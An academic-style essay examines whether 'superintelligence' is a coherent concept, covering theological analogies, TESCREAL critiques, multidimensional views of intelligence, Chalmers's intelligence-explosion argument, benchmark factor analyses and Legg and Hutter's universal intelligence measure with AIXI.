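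Cannon's later definitions show how modest that concept can be. Cannon (2019), in *Scrutinizing Compassion in New God*, defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals across diverse situations, and superintelligence as intelligence greater than that of its evolutionary ancestors "in every way". This definition compares one kind of mind with another and includes no maximum. Cannon (2025), in *Theophanies of the Future*, imagines a superintelligence meeting something that is a superintelligence compared to it. Omniscience doesn't allow this, because no being can know more than one that knows everything. A weakness of the definition is that "in every way" makes it very easy to fail, since a species that surpassed its ancestors in a thousand respects but had a slightly worse memory for smells would not qualify.

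### Barta's argument from trade-offs

In the draft paper *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence*, Walter Barta (2023) tries to apply the theological conflicts to machines without assuming that the machines are unlimited. He replaces "omni-" with "optimally", so a godlike superintelligence would be as capable, knowledgeable and good as anything physical can be. He argues that no machine could be all three.

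1. If a godlike superintelligence exists, it has the best possible capability, the best possible knowledge and the best possible goodness.
2. Unless these three coincide in one design, a machine with the best possible knowledge or capability does not have the best possible goodness.
3. They coincide only if no gain in knowledge or capability, at the limit of what is possible, comes at the expense of goodness.
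4. At least one such gain does come at the expense of goodness.
5. So no godlike superintelligence exists.

The idea comes from engineering, where designers often reach the Pareto frontier, the point where they cannot improve one feature of a product without making another worse. For example, a bigger battery makes a laptop heavier. Barta thinks theologians may be able to escape their version of the problem by thinking of new metaphysical possibilities, whereas engineers cannot change physics.

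The conclusion follows from the premises, but the fourth premise needs more support than Barta gives it. He argues that trade-offs are the normal case and that a single example would be enough. In one of his imagined examples, learning about the smallest particles requires an experiment so energetic that it destroys whoever performs it. In another, a machine learns so much that it discovers that nothing is right or wrong, and stops being good. Barta says such stories deserve some credence because nobody can strictly disprove them, but that is only a reason to think the premise might be true, not to assert it.

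The larger problem is that Barta's argument excludes only a machine with maximal knowledge, power and goodness at once, and Bostrom's definition doesn't require any of these maxima. A machine could fall short of all three and still be far ahead of people in each. Similarly, the training that would produce the fastest possible sprinter would not produce the best possible shot-putter, yet one athlete can easily beat everyone in her town at both. One can also adapt Nagasawa's defence of God by redefining the godlike machine as the best combination of the three that physics allows. This raises the same difficulty that Nagasawa faced, of saying how much goodness is worth how much power.

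Similar conflicts appear in the work of people who want the superlatives to come true. In *Superintelligence, Superlongevity, and Superhappiness* (2026), the transhumanist Pearce predicts that blissful superintelligences will choose to remain ignorant of suffering, because a deep understanding of it "would drive anyone insane". He also thinks that becoming vastly more intelligent would change someone so much that it is doubtful whether one person would have lived the whole of a long life. He admits that these may be contradictions but says they don't matter. Beings that chose not to understand suffering would not be omniscient. They could still count as superintelligent if the definition allows exceptions, though understanding other people's pain would be a strange thing to leave out of the "domains of interest".

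### Where the idea came from

Later critics have focused on the history of the idea. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, the first of which is transhumanism. They argue that eugenicist attitudes, including racism and ableism, survive among people who want to build AGI and lead to systems that harm marginalised groups. They do not accuse everyone in the field, and Globaia, in notes on the paper, points out that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

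*Against TESCREALISM* replies that this is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an idea by its origins. By that reasoning, the essay says, anyone whose great-great-grandfather was a eugenicist would be one too. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh compare the bundling of these movements to a conspiracy theory, and want the political left to develop its own futurism. They also discuss the subject on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). Gebru and Torres could answer that they are describing current attitudes and their present effects. But they would need evidence about the present, and even good evidence would show that the pursuit of AGI is harmful, not that the concept is confused.

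Gebru and Torres make one argument that doesn't depend on history. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks, for which safety protocols are possible, instead of "a presumably all-knowing system such as AGI". "All-knowing" is unfair, since people have general intelligence and are not all-knowing. But the practical worry behind it is sound. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry, and a system designed for no particular purpose is much harder to test.

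In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in *Noema* magazine, O'Sullivan tells a different history. He begins with Cold War strategists at the RAND Corporation, who in his account thought of intelligence as pure calculation, and with Alan Turing, whose test judged a machine by its behaviour alone. He then traces the idea through Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom to the companies that now raise billions by promising to build what they warn against. He compares the writings of Yudkowsky's circle to medieval theology, "brilliant and intricate" but cut off from how AI was actually developing. His main complaint is that talk of superintelligence makes the companies look like humanity's guardians and draws attention away from warehouse workers whom algorithms already monitor.

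O'Sullivan draws more cautious conclusions than Carrico. He grants that the concept has some merit and that abstract reasoning about it clarified questions of control, and he says that his case for democratic control doesn't depend on whether superintelligence arrives. *Political Genealogies for Conspiracy Theories, Debunked* (Stamatiadis-Bréhier, 2025) describes a political genealogy as an account of the social conditions in which a belief spreads, which is not chiefly about whether the belief is justified. O'Sullivan's essay fits this description. The idea of superintelligence could be coherent even if O'Sullivan is right about who benefits from it.

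*The Great Idolatry* traces the opposition to TESCREAL back to Catholic attacks on Calvinism and Jansenism during the Reformation. If that history is right, and if religious ancestry were enough to discredit an idea, it would discredit Gebru and Torres's criticism too. Sherbert (2024), in *Transhumanism*, treats religious ancestry more neutrally. He sees transhumanism as Christian ideology surviving in secular form, and thinks it has kept both beneficial and dangerous features.

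### One word for knowledge and power

In Carrico's scheme, superintelligence corresponded only to omniscience, and futurists needed a second term for omnipotence. Later writers often include both in superintelligence. Barta equates superintelligence with omniscience in *A Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem*, the forum post that accompanies his draft, but the draft also includes the greatest possible capability in "godlike superintelligence". *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?* discusses superintelligent beings who are "autopotent", meaning that they completely understand themselves and have complete power over themselves. Carrico himself departs from this scheme when he mocks the hope for a superintelligent "Robot God" that will solve all our problems.

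A forecast can easily move from omniscience to omnipotence without an argument for the step. Bostrom defines superintelligence in terms of cognitive performance, but what a system can do with its knowledge also depends on its tools, materials and time. For example, a seismologist who could predict an earthquake to the minute would still be unable to stop it.

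## Whether intelligence is a scale that extends above humans

Words such as "smarter" and "far above" imply that intelligence is a single scale, with mice near the bottom, people higher up and room above them for machines. *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) denies that such a scale exists. If Kelly is right, a forecaster who predicts a machine "smarter than humans" has not yet said what it would be like.

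### Kelly's argument against the ladder

Kelly, a technology writer, complains that people treat intelligence like loudness, as a single quantity that can keep increasing. He compares this to the old picture of evolution as a ladder, which fish climbed to become reptiles and then mammals. A more accurate chart shows the history of life as a disc that grows outwards from the earliest organisms. Every living species, including cockroaches and bacteria, is on the rim, and none is more evolved than the others.

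Kelly thinks intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale. Nobody has a measurement that would put a parrot, an octopus, a horse and a gorilla in order of intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, yet people are much better than squirrels at most other things. Kelly expects machines to have similarly uneven abilities, including some kinds of thinking that no animal has. He thinks such machines would be different from people and often more useful, but not above them, and he calls "smarter than humans" a "meaningless concept".

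Kelly has good evidence that intelligence has many dimensions, but this doesn't make "smarter than humans" meaningless, and he doesn't treat it as meaningless. He predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better", which can be true or false only if doing everything better is a meaningful description. He supports the prediction with reasons to think such a machine is unlikely. After two centuries of industry, for example, machines can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical thing the person does. Kelly also appeals to the engineer's rule that a device with many functions, such as a Swiss Army knife, performs each of them worse than a specialised tool.

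The reply to Barta's argument from trade-offs also applies to the engineer's rule. A general-purpose machine could be worse than specialised machines at every task and still be better than people, just as a modern phone takes worse pictures than the best cameras but better ones than many cameras sold thirty years ago.

### Better on every dimension

An example with three abilities shows what many dimensions do and don't rule out. The scores are invented, and each is out of 100.

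| | Calculation | Recall | Judging other people's intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| System X | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| System Y | 95 | 95 | 85 |

Kelly's argument works for system X, which is far better than the human at calculation and recall but far worse at judging intentions. Whether X is smarter overall depends on how much each ability counts. With equal weights, X averages about 73 and the human about 67. If judging intentions counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, X drops to 65 and the human rises to 70. The two tie when judging intentions has a weight of three sevenths, or about 43%, and the scores don't determine whether the right weight is higher or lower than that.

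System Y is better than the human at all three, so it comes out ahead whatever the weights are. Y dominates the human, meaning that it is at least as good on every ability compared and better on at least one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes this reply to Kelly's argument in *Human Compatible*. One system can be superior on every dimension of intelligence, even if there are many.

Establishing dominance only requires knowing which of two systems is better at each ability, without deciding whether ten points of recall are worth as much as ten points of calculation. Because it uses only these rankings, dominance does not show how much better a system is. Y beats the human by 35 points on two abilities but by only 5 on the third, and someone who accepts Bostrom's definition still has to decide whether that is enough for Y to "greatly" exceed human performance.

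The result also depends on which abilities are on the list. If someone adds comforting a frightened child, at which the human scores 70 and Y scores 30, Y no longer dominates. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all" allows for a few exceptions of this kind, but the number of exceptions depends on how finely one divides the abilities. X beats the human at two abilities out of three. If a critic splits the third into ten, such as judging the intentions of friends, strangers, children and rivals, and X is poor at all ten, then the same X beats the human at only two out of twelve.

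### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that anyone can draw up the list and assign the weights without being arbitrary. Suppose that a researcher sorts all cognitive tasks into types, decides how much each type matters and combines a system's results into a single score of 3.56. Another researcher could sort and weight the tasks differently, get a very different score and have just as good a claim to be measuring general intelligence. (The best-known attempt to avoid this choice is to average over every computable task.)

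They reject what they call the linear model, in which AI starts out narrow, reaches the human level and goes on to superintelligence. Part of their objection is that humans are an odd standard. People learn languages easily but can keep only a few things in mind at once, and they can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Judging machines mainly by human tasks may be as unfair as a dolphin judging people by how well they cope in the sea.

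Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" or "strange" according to how closely it resembles human intelligence. They expect AI to be strange, with superhuman abilities in some areas, subhuman ones in others, and surprising mistakes even in areas where it is usually excellent. For example, a normally reliable image classifier may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this shows only that the classifier has a blind spot, although if intelligence were a single quantity, a mistake that no human would make might show that the classifier was nowhere near the human level. Optical illusions fool people, but we don't conclude that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that usually accompany a high score in people.

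This is a convincing case against expecting AI to pass through a stage at which it resembles a person, but it is less damaging to the concept of superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe a superintelligence as a system with no significant intellectual deficits compared with humans, and they say that an uneven system is much more likely. Like Kelly, they are making a prediction about a machine they can describe. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as machines work differently from brains. But a difference in design doesn't by itself show whether people or machines will be ahead. Calculators, for example, work very differently from brains, and people have no advantage over them in long division.

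### Realists and pluralists

Some researchers think there is a more fundamental problem than weighting. Oldenburg and colleagues contrast realists with pluralists, who think of intelligence as many capacities tied to particular creatures and settings. Realists hold that one universal process underlies all intelligence, that science can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approach it.

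The two sides disagree even about what counts as the same task. A realist can say that a desert ant and a hiker both plan a path under uncertainty and differ only in their methods. A pluralist answers that "path planning" is a description that an observer imposes. The ant and the hiker have different bodies, needs and surroundings, so in the pluralist's view they are solving different problems, and the question of which does better has no answer.

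If pluralists are right about this, the table of three abilities is a mistake, because its columns assume that different systems can have more or less of the same ability. The pluralist view is plausible for ants and hikers, but much less so for a machine and a person who play each other at chess or try to prove the same theorem. Their methods may differ completely, but a third party can check who won or whether the proof is valid. The definition of superintelligence relies on comparisons like these and doesn't require ranking an ant against an octopus.

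Pluralism also has a drawback, which Oldenburg and colleagues point out. If any way of thinking that suits a creature's surroundings counts as intelligence, then every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest a pluralist might do better to ask how efficient a system is in its setting or how dangerous it is to others. A pluralist could therefore take warnings about powerful AI seriously without calling any machine superintelligent.

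Realism doesn't guarantee a simple ranking. Oldenburg and colleagues note that the realist's best possible way of turning computing resources into performance may depend on the resources available. One system might be the best for its small memory and another the best for its limited time, without either ranking higher on a common scale.

### The measure in Chalmers's argument

Dominance is enough to rank a machine above people, but a forecast of explosive growth also requires intelligence to be a quantity that can be plotted. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark, a graph of exponential growth in intelligence must have intelligence on its vertical axis.

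Chalmers's version of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion relies on a measure of intelligence, because it compares how far each machine surpasses its designers. He calls a machine more intelligent than any human "AI+" and a superintelligence "AI++". He argues that an AI+ can design a machine that surpasses it by at least as much as it surpassed the people who built it. The new machine can do the same in turn, and after enough generations there is an AI++, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it.

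This depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation of systems is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level after forty-nine improvements. But if the first improvement is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. Thorstad thinks something like the second pattern is more likely over the long run, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

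In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers says he is mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper concentrated on the proportionality thesis. He also repeats a parody he heard from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. A "superteacher" would surpass all existing teachers, including at teaching people to teach, so superteachers would train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone would expect this. The obvious explanation is that a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, partly because human brains can absorb only so much. Someone who believes in the intelligence explosion has to explain why designing machines is different. One possible answer is that a designer can give a machine more memory, whereas a teacher has to work with the brains pupils already have.

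The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure. The table below gives the same five machines, each of which designed the next, invented scores on three scales.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale A | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
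| Scale B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Scale C | 67 | 80 | 89 | 94 | 97 |

On scale A, each machine is twice as intelligent as the last, and the proportionality thesis holds. Scale B is the base-2 logarithm of scale A (the power to which 2 must be raised to give the score on A). On this scale each machine scores one point more than the last, so the rate of improvement falls from 100% to 25%, and the thesis fails. On scale C the gains shrink so quickly that no machine in the series reaches 100. All three scales put the machines in the same order, and the choice of scale doesn't change what the machines can do.

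Chalmers responds by considering only measures that agree well enough with people's intuitions about intelligence. This excludes absurd measures but may still allow too many. People often agree about which of two colleagues is cleverer, but "twice as clever" may be meaningless, as "twice as polite" seems to be. If so, nothing determines whether the growth is proportionate, and the charge of indeterminacy is justified.

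### An explosion without intelligence

A better answer is to talk about particular abilities, since rescaling doesn't affect what a machine can do. Chalmers does this in the section of his paper titled "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", where he replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H, and makes three assumptions.

1. G is self-amplifying, so that increases in G bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with G.
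2. People can create systems that have more G than they do.
3. G is correlated with H, a capacity people care about, in such a way that a large enough increase in G always produces some increase in H.

For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. Better programmers write programs that program better than they do, and reasoning improves along with programming ability. H could also be the capacity to do science, make weapons or be happy, but each choice needs its own evidence. Chalmers finds the correlation more plausible for science than for happiness, though he adds that a brilliant designer might at least be able to create happy systems without being happy itself.

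This version of Chalmers's argument no longer requires intelligence to be a single thing, so many pluralists can accept it. He also grants that abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in machines. His argument requires only that they be correlated within some type of machine that people can build.

The new version still depends partly on measurement. Its first assumption mentions proportionate increases, so two people who scored programming ability on scales A and B could disagree about whether it was true. But programming ability is much easier to connect to things one can count, such as how long a program takes to run or how many errors it contains. A forecast that machines will write a certain kind of program in a minute instead of a month is definite, whether or not the change amounts to a particular increase in "intelligence".

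The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument in New York, complained that it connected an unspecified quantity to unspecified capacities through an unspecified mathematical function. The published paper addresses part of this complaint by defining the relations between G and H and suggesting candidates for both. A conditional argument can also legitimately leave G open, just as a proof can cover all triangles without specifying one. But Pigliucci is right that the argument gives no basis for a prediction until someone picks a G and shows that it is self-amplifying.

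Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure will at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously. He added that the argument might also work with a less human-centred measure. The first reply is good, but it makes "superintelligent" mean roughly "far better than people at the things people care about". This fits Bostrom's definition, which mentions only "domains of interest", but it means the measure can no longer be called neutral.

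### What test scores show

Whether abilities rise together in machines is partly an empirical question. The main evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Researchers can put the scores in a table with a row for every model and a column for every benchmark. They can then use principal component analysis, a relative of the factor analysis that psychologists apply to mental tests, to find the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If the models that do well on one benchmark do well on all of them, a single sum will account for most of that variation.

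Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, published an analysis of this kind in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. It covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and the analyst estimated missing scores from similar entries. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and Epoch AI calls it "general capability" because every benchmark counted positively towards it. The analyst also ran the calculation on random data of the same shape to see how large a component could arise by chance. Only one other component was even borderline on this check. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and mathematics, and the five highest were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's model.

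In another analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models in the same order, and a correlation of 0 would mean that their rankings were unrelated. A model's result in one subject therefore predicts its results in others fairly well.

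The share of variation in test scores that a single component explains varies a good deal with the choice of models and tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one component explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with a typical 40–60% for people taking mental tests. Krakauer cites an earlier and much larger analysis by Ilić and Gignac, who found a share of 66% for 591 models on 12 benchmarks. They concluded that the models should be credited with general achievement rather than general intelligence, because the tests mostly reflected acquired knowledge.

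Krakauer also divided the models by release date. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. This may mean models are becoming more specialised, but the later group contained just four models, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

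One reason to be careful with all these figures is that comparing AI models across several years raises the correlations between their scores. Early models are bad at almost everything, and recent ones are good at almost everything. Similarly, if someone tested every pupil in a school on reading and arithmetic and recorded their shoe sizes, the three would rise together, and one component would explain most of the differences, because older pupils read better, calculate better and have bigger feet. Krakauer and Epoch AI both warn of this effect, and Krakauer adds that models learn from much of the same text and that companies work to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks.

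Epoch AI offers two explanations of the general component, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, developers improve everything by improving one underlying ability. In the contingent case, there are many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. The benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on programming tasks and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. This matters for Chalmers's third assumption because, if the contingent explanation is right, a machine that makes itself a better programmer won't become a better scientist without extra work.

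### The best model on average

Because the scores agree so well, Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI says the index can compare models released years apart, even when the older benchmarks have become too easy to separate the newer models. The number has no meaning on its own, so Epoch AI gives it one by fitting an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which shows a model's expected score at any level of the index.

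The model with the highest index need not be the best at everything. Suppose it scores 55% on a difficult science test, while a rival with a lower index scores 65%. If the gap is real, which model is more capable depends on the task. But the gap might not be real. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and warn that overall scores contain substantial measurement noise, which makes real differences hard to identify.

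None of these analyses included people alongside the AI models. The general component describes how the models differ from one another, so it doesn't show that humans belong on the same scale. A person might do worse than every model on a test of specialised knowledge but better than all of them at a simple visual puzzle. Kelly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe this uneven pattern, which is compatible with a strong correlation among models.

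### Correlation and ceilings

Even a perfect correlation among tests would not show that the scale continues upwards without end, because it describes only how existing systems vary and is not evidence about systems beyond the best of them. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size may correlate closely with reading ability, but feet eventually stop growing.

Krakauer's scale gives 0 to the weakest model in his sample and 100 to the strongest, so a score of 100 means only that nothing in the sample did better. The benchmarks themselves have a ceiling, because no one can answer more than 100% of the questions correctly. When Krakauer fitted growth curves to the best scores over time, the curve for one programming benchmark levelled off above that ceiling, at 104%.

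The Epoch Capabilities Index has no highest value because it uses S-shaped curves, on which the expected score for each benchmark approaches its maximum as the index rises but never reaches it. This does not show that capability has no maximum, since even an infinitely high index would mean only full marks on the existing benchmarks. Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks when the old ones become too easy, but how long that can continue depends on whether there are harder problems that some system could solve, which cannot be determined from the statistics.

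Some abilities, such as playing noughts and crosses, have a known ceiling. A machine might add two numbers faster than a person who gets the right answer, but it can't add them more correctly. With other abilities, such as proving theorems, there will always be harder problems, though a particular machine may be unable to solve them. Realists about intelligence have their own reason to expect a ceiling, since nothing could improve on a best possible method of solving problems.

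Kelly thinks every dimension of intelligence is finite, because every physical quantity is, and he asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum. Chalmers answers that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the limit. He also thinks minds can vary in so many ways that designers are unlikely to get stuck at the human level, particularly since they can jump to a very different design, which evolution cannot easily do. Chalmers has the better argument on this point, and machines have already surpassed humans at arithmetic and chess. But his argument supports only a scale that extends some distance above people, so a forecast that depends on a mind without limits needs a different argument.

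## Defining intelligence across all possible tasks

Scoring minds on a list of tasks requires choosing the tasks and deciding how much each one counts. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to make both choices without referring to humans. They included every task that a computer could set and gave more weight to tasks with simpler descriptions. This gives any agent a single score, so if the definition works, "far more intelligent than a human" has an exact meaning.

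### The formula

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins after a correct guess. Guessing one head every time is best if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an intelligent player will notice and change the guess. Nobody has to explain the goal to the agent, because it can learn what to do from the rewards, as a dog learns from treats.

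The universal intelligence of an agent is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule for choosing the next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions |
| μ | An environment: a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1 |
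| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit |
| Σ | The sum over all environments whose probabilities a program can calculate |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

An agent's score is the sum of its expected rewards across all environments, each multiplied by that environment's weight. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1. Universal intelligence therefore has a ceiling, which ever better machines could approach but never pass.

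### Why simple environments count for more

If infinitely many environments all had the same weight, the weights would add up to infinity, so some must count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, and measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. A trillion zeros are simple because a very short program can print them. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight.

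Legg and Hutter base their weights on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, and Legg and Hutter conclude that preferring simple explanations is part of being intelligent. Their weights therefore ensure that an agent with this preference scores well on average.

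A simple environment can be hard. The rules of Go fit on a page, but people spend their lives trying to master the game. A very complicated environment is easy if the agent gets the full reward whatever it does.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to define intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection is reasonable because Occam's razor is advice about what to believe when the evidence leaves several possibilities open. It doesn't obviously follow that success in a simple world shows more intelligence than success in a complicated one.

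Legg and Hutter say that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, has very low universal intelligence, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that only records which actions have led to reward would score higher. They accept this because they want to measure generality. They are less sure how people would score, since human brains are specialised for processing information from human senses, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might not be far behind. Even if the definition gives "more intelligent than a human" an exact meaning, nobody knows what score a human would get.

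### The agent with the highest score

The agent that maximises the score is called AIXI. Hutter described it before he and Legg proposed the measure.

1. AIXI begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives each one the weight in the formula.
2. After each observation and reward, it raises the weights of the environments that made them likely and lowers the others.
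3. For each action it could take next, it considers every possible future and calculates the total reward it can expect.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected reward.

No computer could run AIXI. Finding the shortest program that produces a given output requires ruling out every shorter one, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine whether a program will ever finish running. Even if someone supplied the lengths of the shortest programs, considering every possible future would take far too long. AIXI is an unreachable ideal that helps people reason about intelligence.

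AIXI is not omniscient, however. It begins without knowing which environment it is in, and it can make fatal mistakes. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which someone points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?". The player keeps the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player will say yes, but on that round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A dim player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. An agent can therefore be as intelligent as possible and still do worse than a less intelligent one if it lacks the information it needs.

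Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because it depends on program lengths that can't be calculated. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a large sample of environments, using a measure of complexity that also accounts for running time. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) presents an approximation meant as a practical test.

### How the weights decide the ranking

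Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A can expect a reward of 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B can expect 0.3 and 0.9.

| Weights of the two environments | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 | 0.15 + 0.225 = 0.375 |
| 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.225 + 0.10 = 0.325 | 0.075 + 0.45 = 0.525 |

A is more intelligent under the first pair of weights and B is under the second, although neither agent has changed. A scores higher only if the first environment's weight is more than about 1.17 times the second's. A one-bit difference in program length is enough to determine which agent scores higher, because it makes one weight double the other.

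A program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for playing chess, the shortest program for a chess environment might be a single word. The formula therefore requires a choice of reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter knew this and thought the effect would usually be small. Any reference machine can simulate any other if it is first given a translation program, so switching machines changes every program length by at most the length of the translator. But even a ten-bit translator can multiply or divide an environment's weight by 1,024.

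### Making any agent look brilliant or stupid

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how serious this problem is. They chose an arbitrary computable policy, such as doing nothing, and constructed a reference machine that gives a very large weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from it, the reward is zero from then on, which they call going to hell.

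An AIXI with these weights keeps following the policy as long as it expects some small reward for doing so. Because it never tries anything else, it never discovers that the threat is empty. Leike and Hutter compare this to obeying a dogma out of fear, and derive three results.

- An AIXI that uses one machine's weights can score as close as one likes to the lowest possible score on another machine's weights.
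- For any AIXI, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost 0 and some other agents score almost 1. The proof uses an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to the maximum reward. Nothing else about AIXI matters, so the same trick works against any agent whose first action is fixed.
- For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close as one likes to the maximum.

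Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another set of weights, which prevents a computable version of AIXI from taking any action.

They also prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. Wherever two agents first act differently, some environment rewards one agent's action and punishes the other's. A machine can still dominate people, but only on a restricted list of abilities. If "all domains" meant all computable environments, a machine better than humans in all domains would be impossible. Bostrom's definition avoids this because it covers only "domains of interest".

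One answer is to allow only natural reference machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but it is hard to define "natural" in a way that excludes them. The mathematician Markus Müller tried to do so by considering how easily machines can simulate one another, but found that his method had no solution. Another proposal is to require short translators to and from some standard machine, but someone still has to choose that machine. This requirement may not exclude much either. If the agent departs from the dogma only when it expects a reward below a thousandth, the translator in one direction needs at most ten bits.

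Another answer is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp whose average performance eventually approaches the best available, whatever the reference machine. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard. An agent can meet it by falling into a trap it can't escape, because no action is then better than any other. BayesExp also has to try actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

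These results make a convincing case that universal intelligence is indeterminate. The formula ranks agents only after someone has chosen a reference machine, and it doesn't determine that choice. But the results don't show that switching between reasonable reference machines would change the ranking of every pair of agents. An agent that learns quickly in a wide range of ordinary environments will score higher than one that does nothing, unless someone chooses the weights on those environments to prevent it.

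### What the no-free-lunch theorems say

Critics sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that general intelligence is impossible. The computer scientist David Wolpert published the first of them in the 1990s, and his 2020 paper *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* explains what they imply. One theorem is about search, in which an algorithm tries different inputs to find one with a good result. Another is about learning, in which an algorithm uses examples to predict new cases.

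- **Search:** Take every possible way of assigning results to inputs, and give each one equal weight. After trying the same number of different inputs, any two search algorithms will have done equally well on average.
- **Learning:** Take every possible rule that fits the examples, and give each one equal weight. For standard ways of counting errors, any two learning algorithms will on average make equally many errors on cases outside the examples.

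For example, suppose that three mornings have been sunny and someone has to predict the fourth. Two four-day records fit the evidence, one ending in sun and one in rain. If both have equal weight, a forecaster who expects the weather to continue and one who expects it to change will each be right half the time. Fifty sunny mornings would make no difference, because sun and rain on the next morning would still have equal weight.

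This happens because giving every possibility equal weight makes the past irrelevant to the future. Almost all the possibilities are patternless. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) notes that very few strings of ones and zeros have a description much shorter than the string itself. At most about two in a million can be shortened by 20 bits. The paper argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks are suited to it. If nine in ten sunny mornings are followed by another, the first forecaster will be right 90% of the time and the second only 10%.

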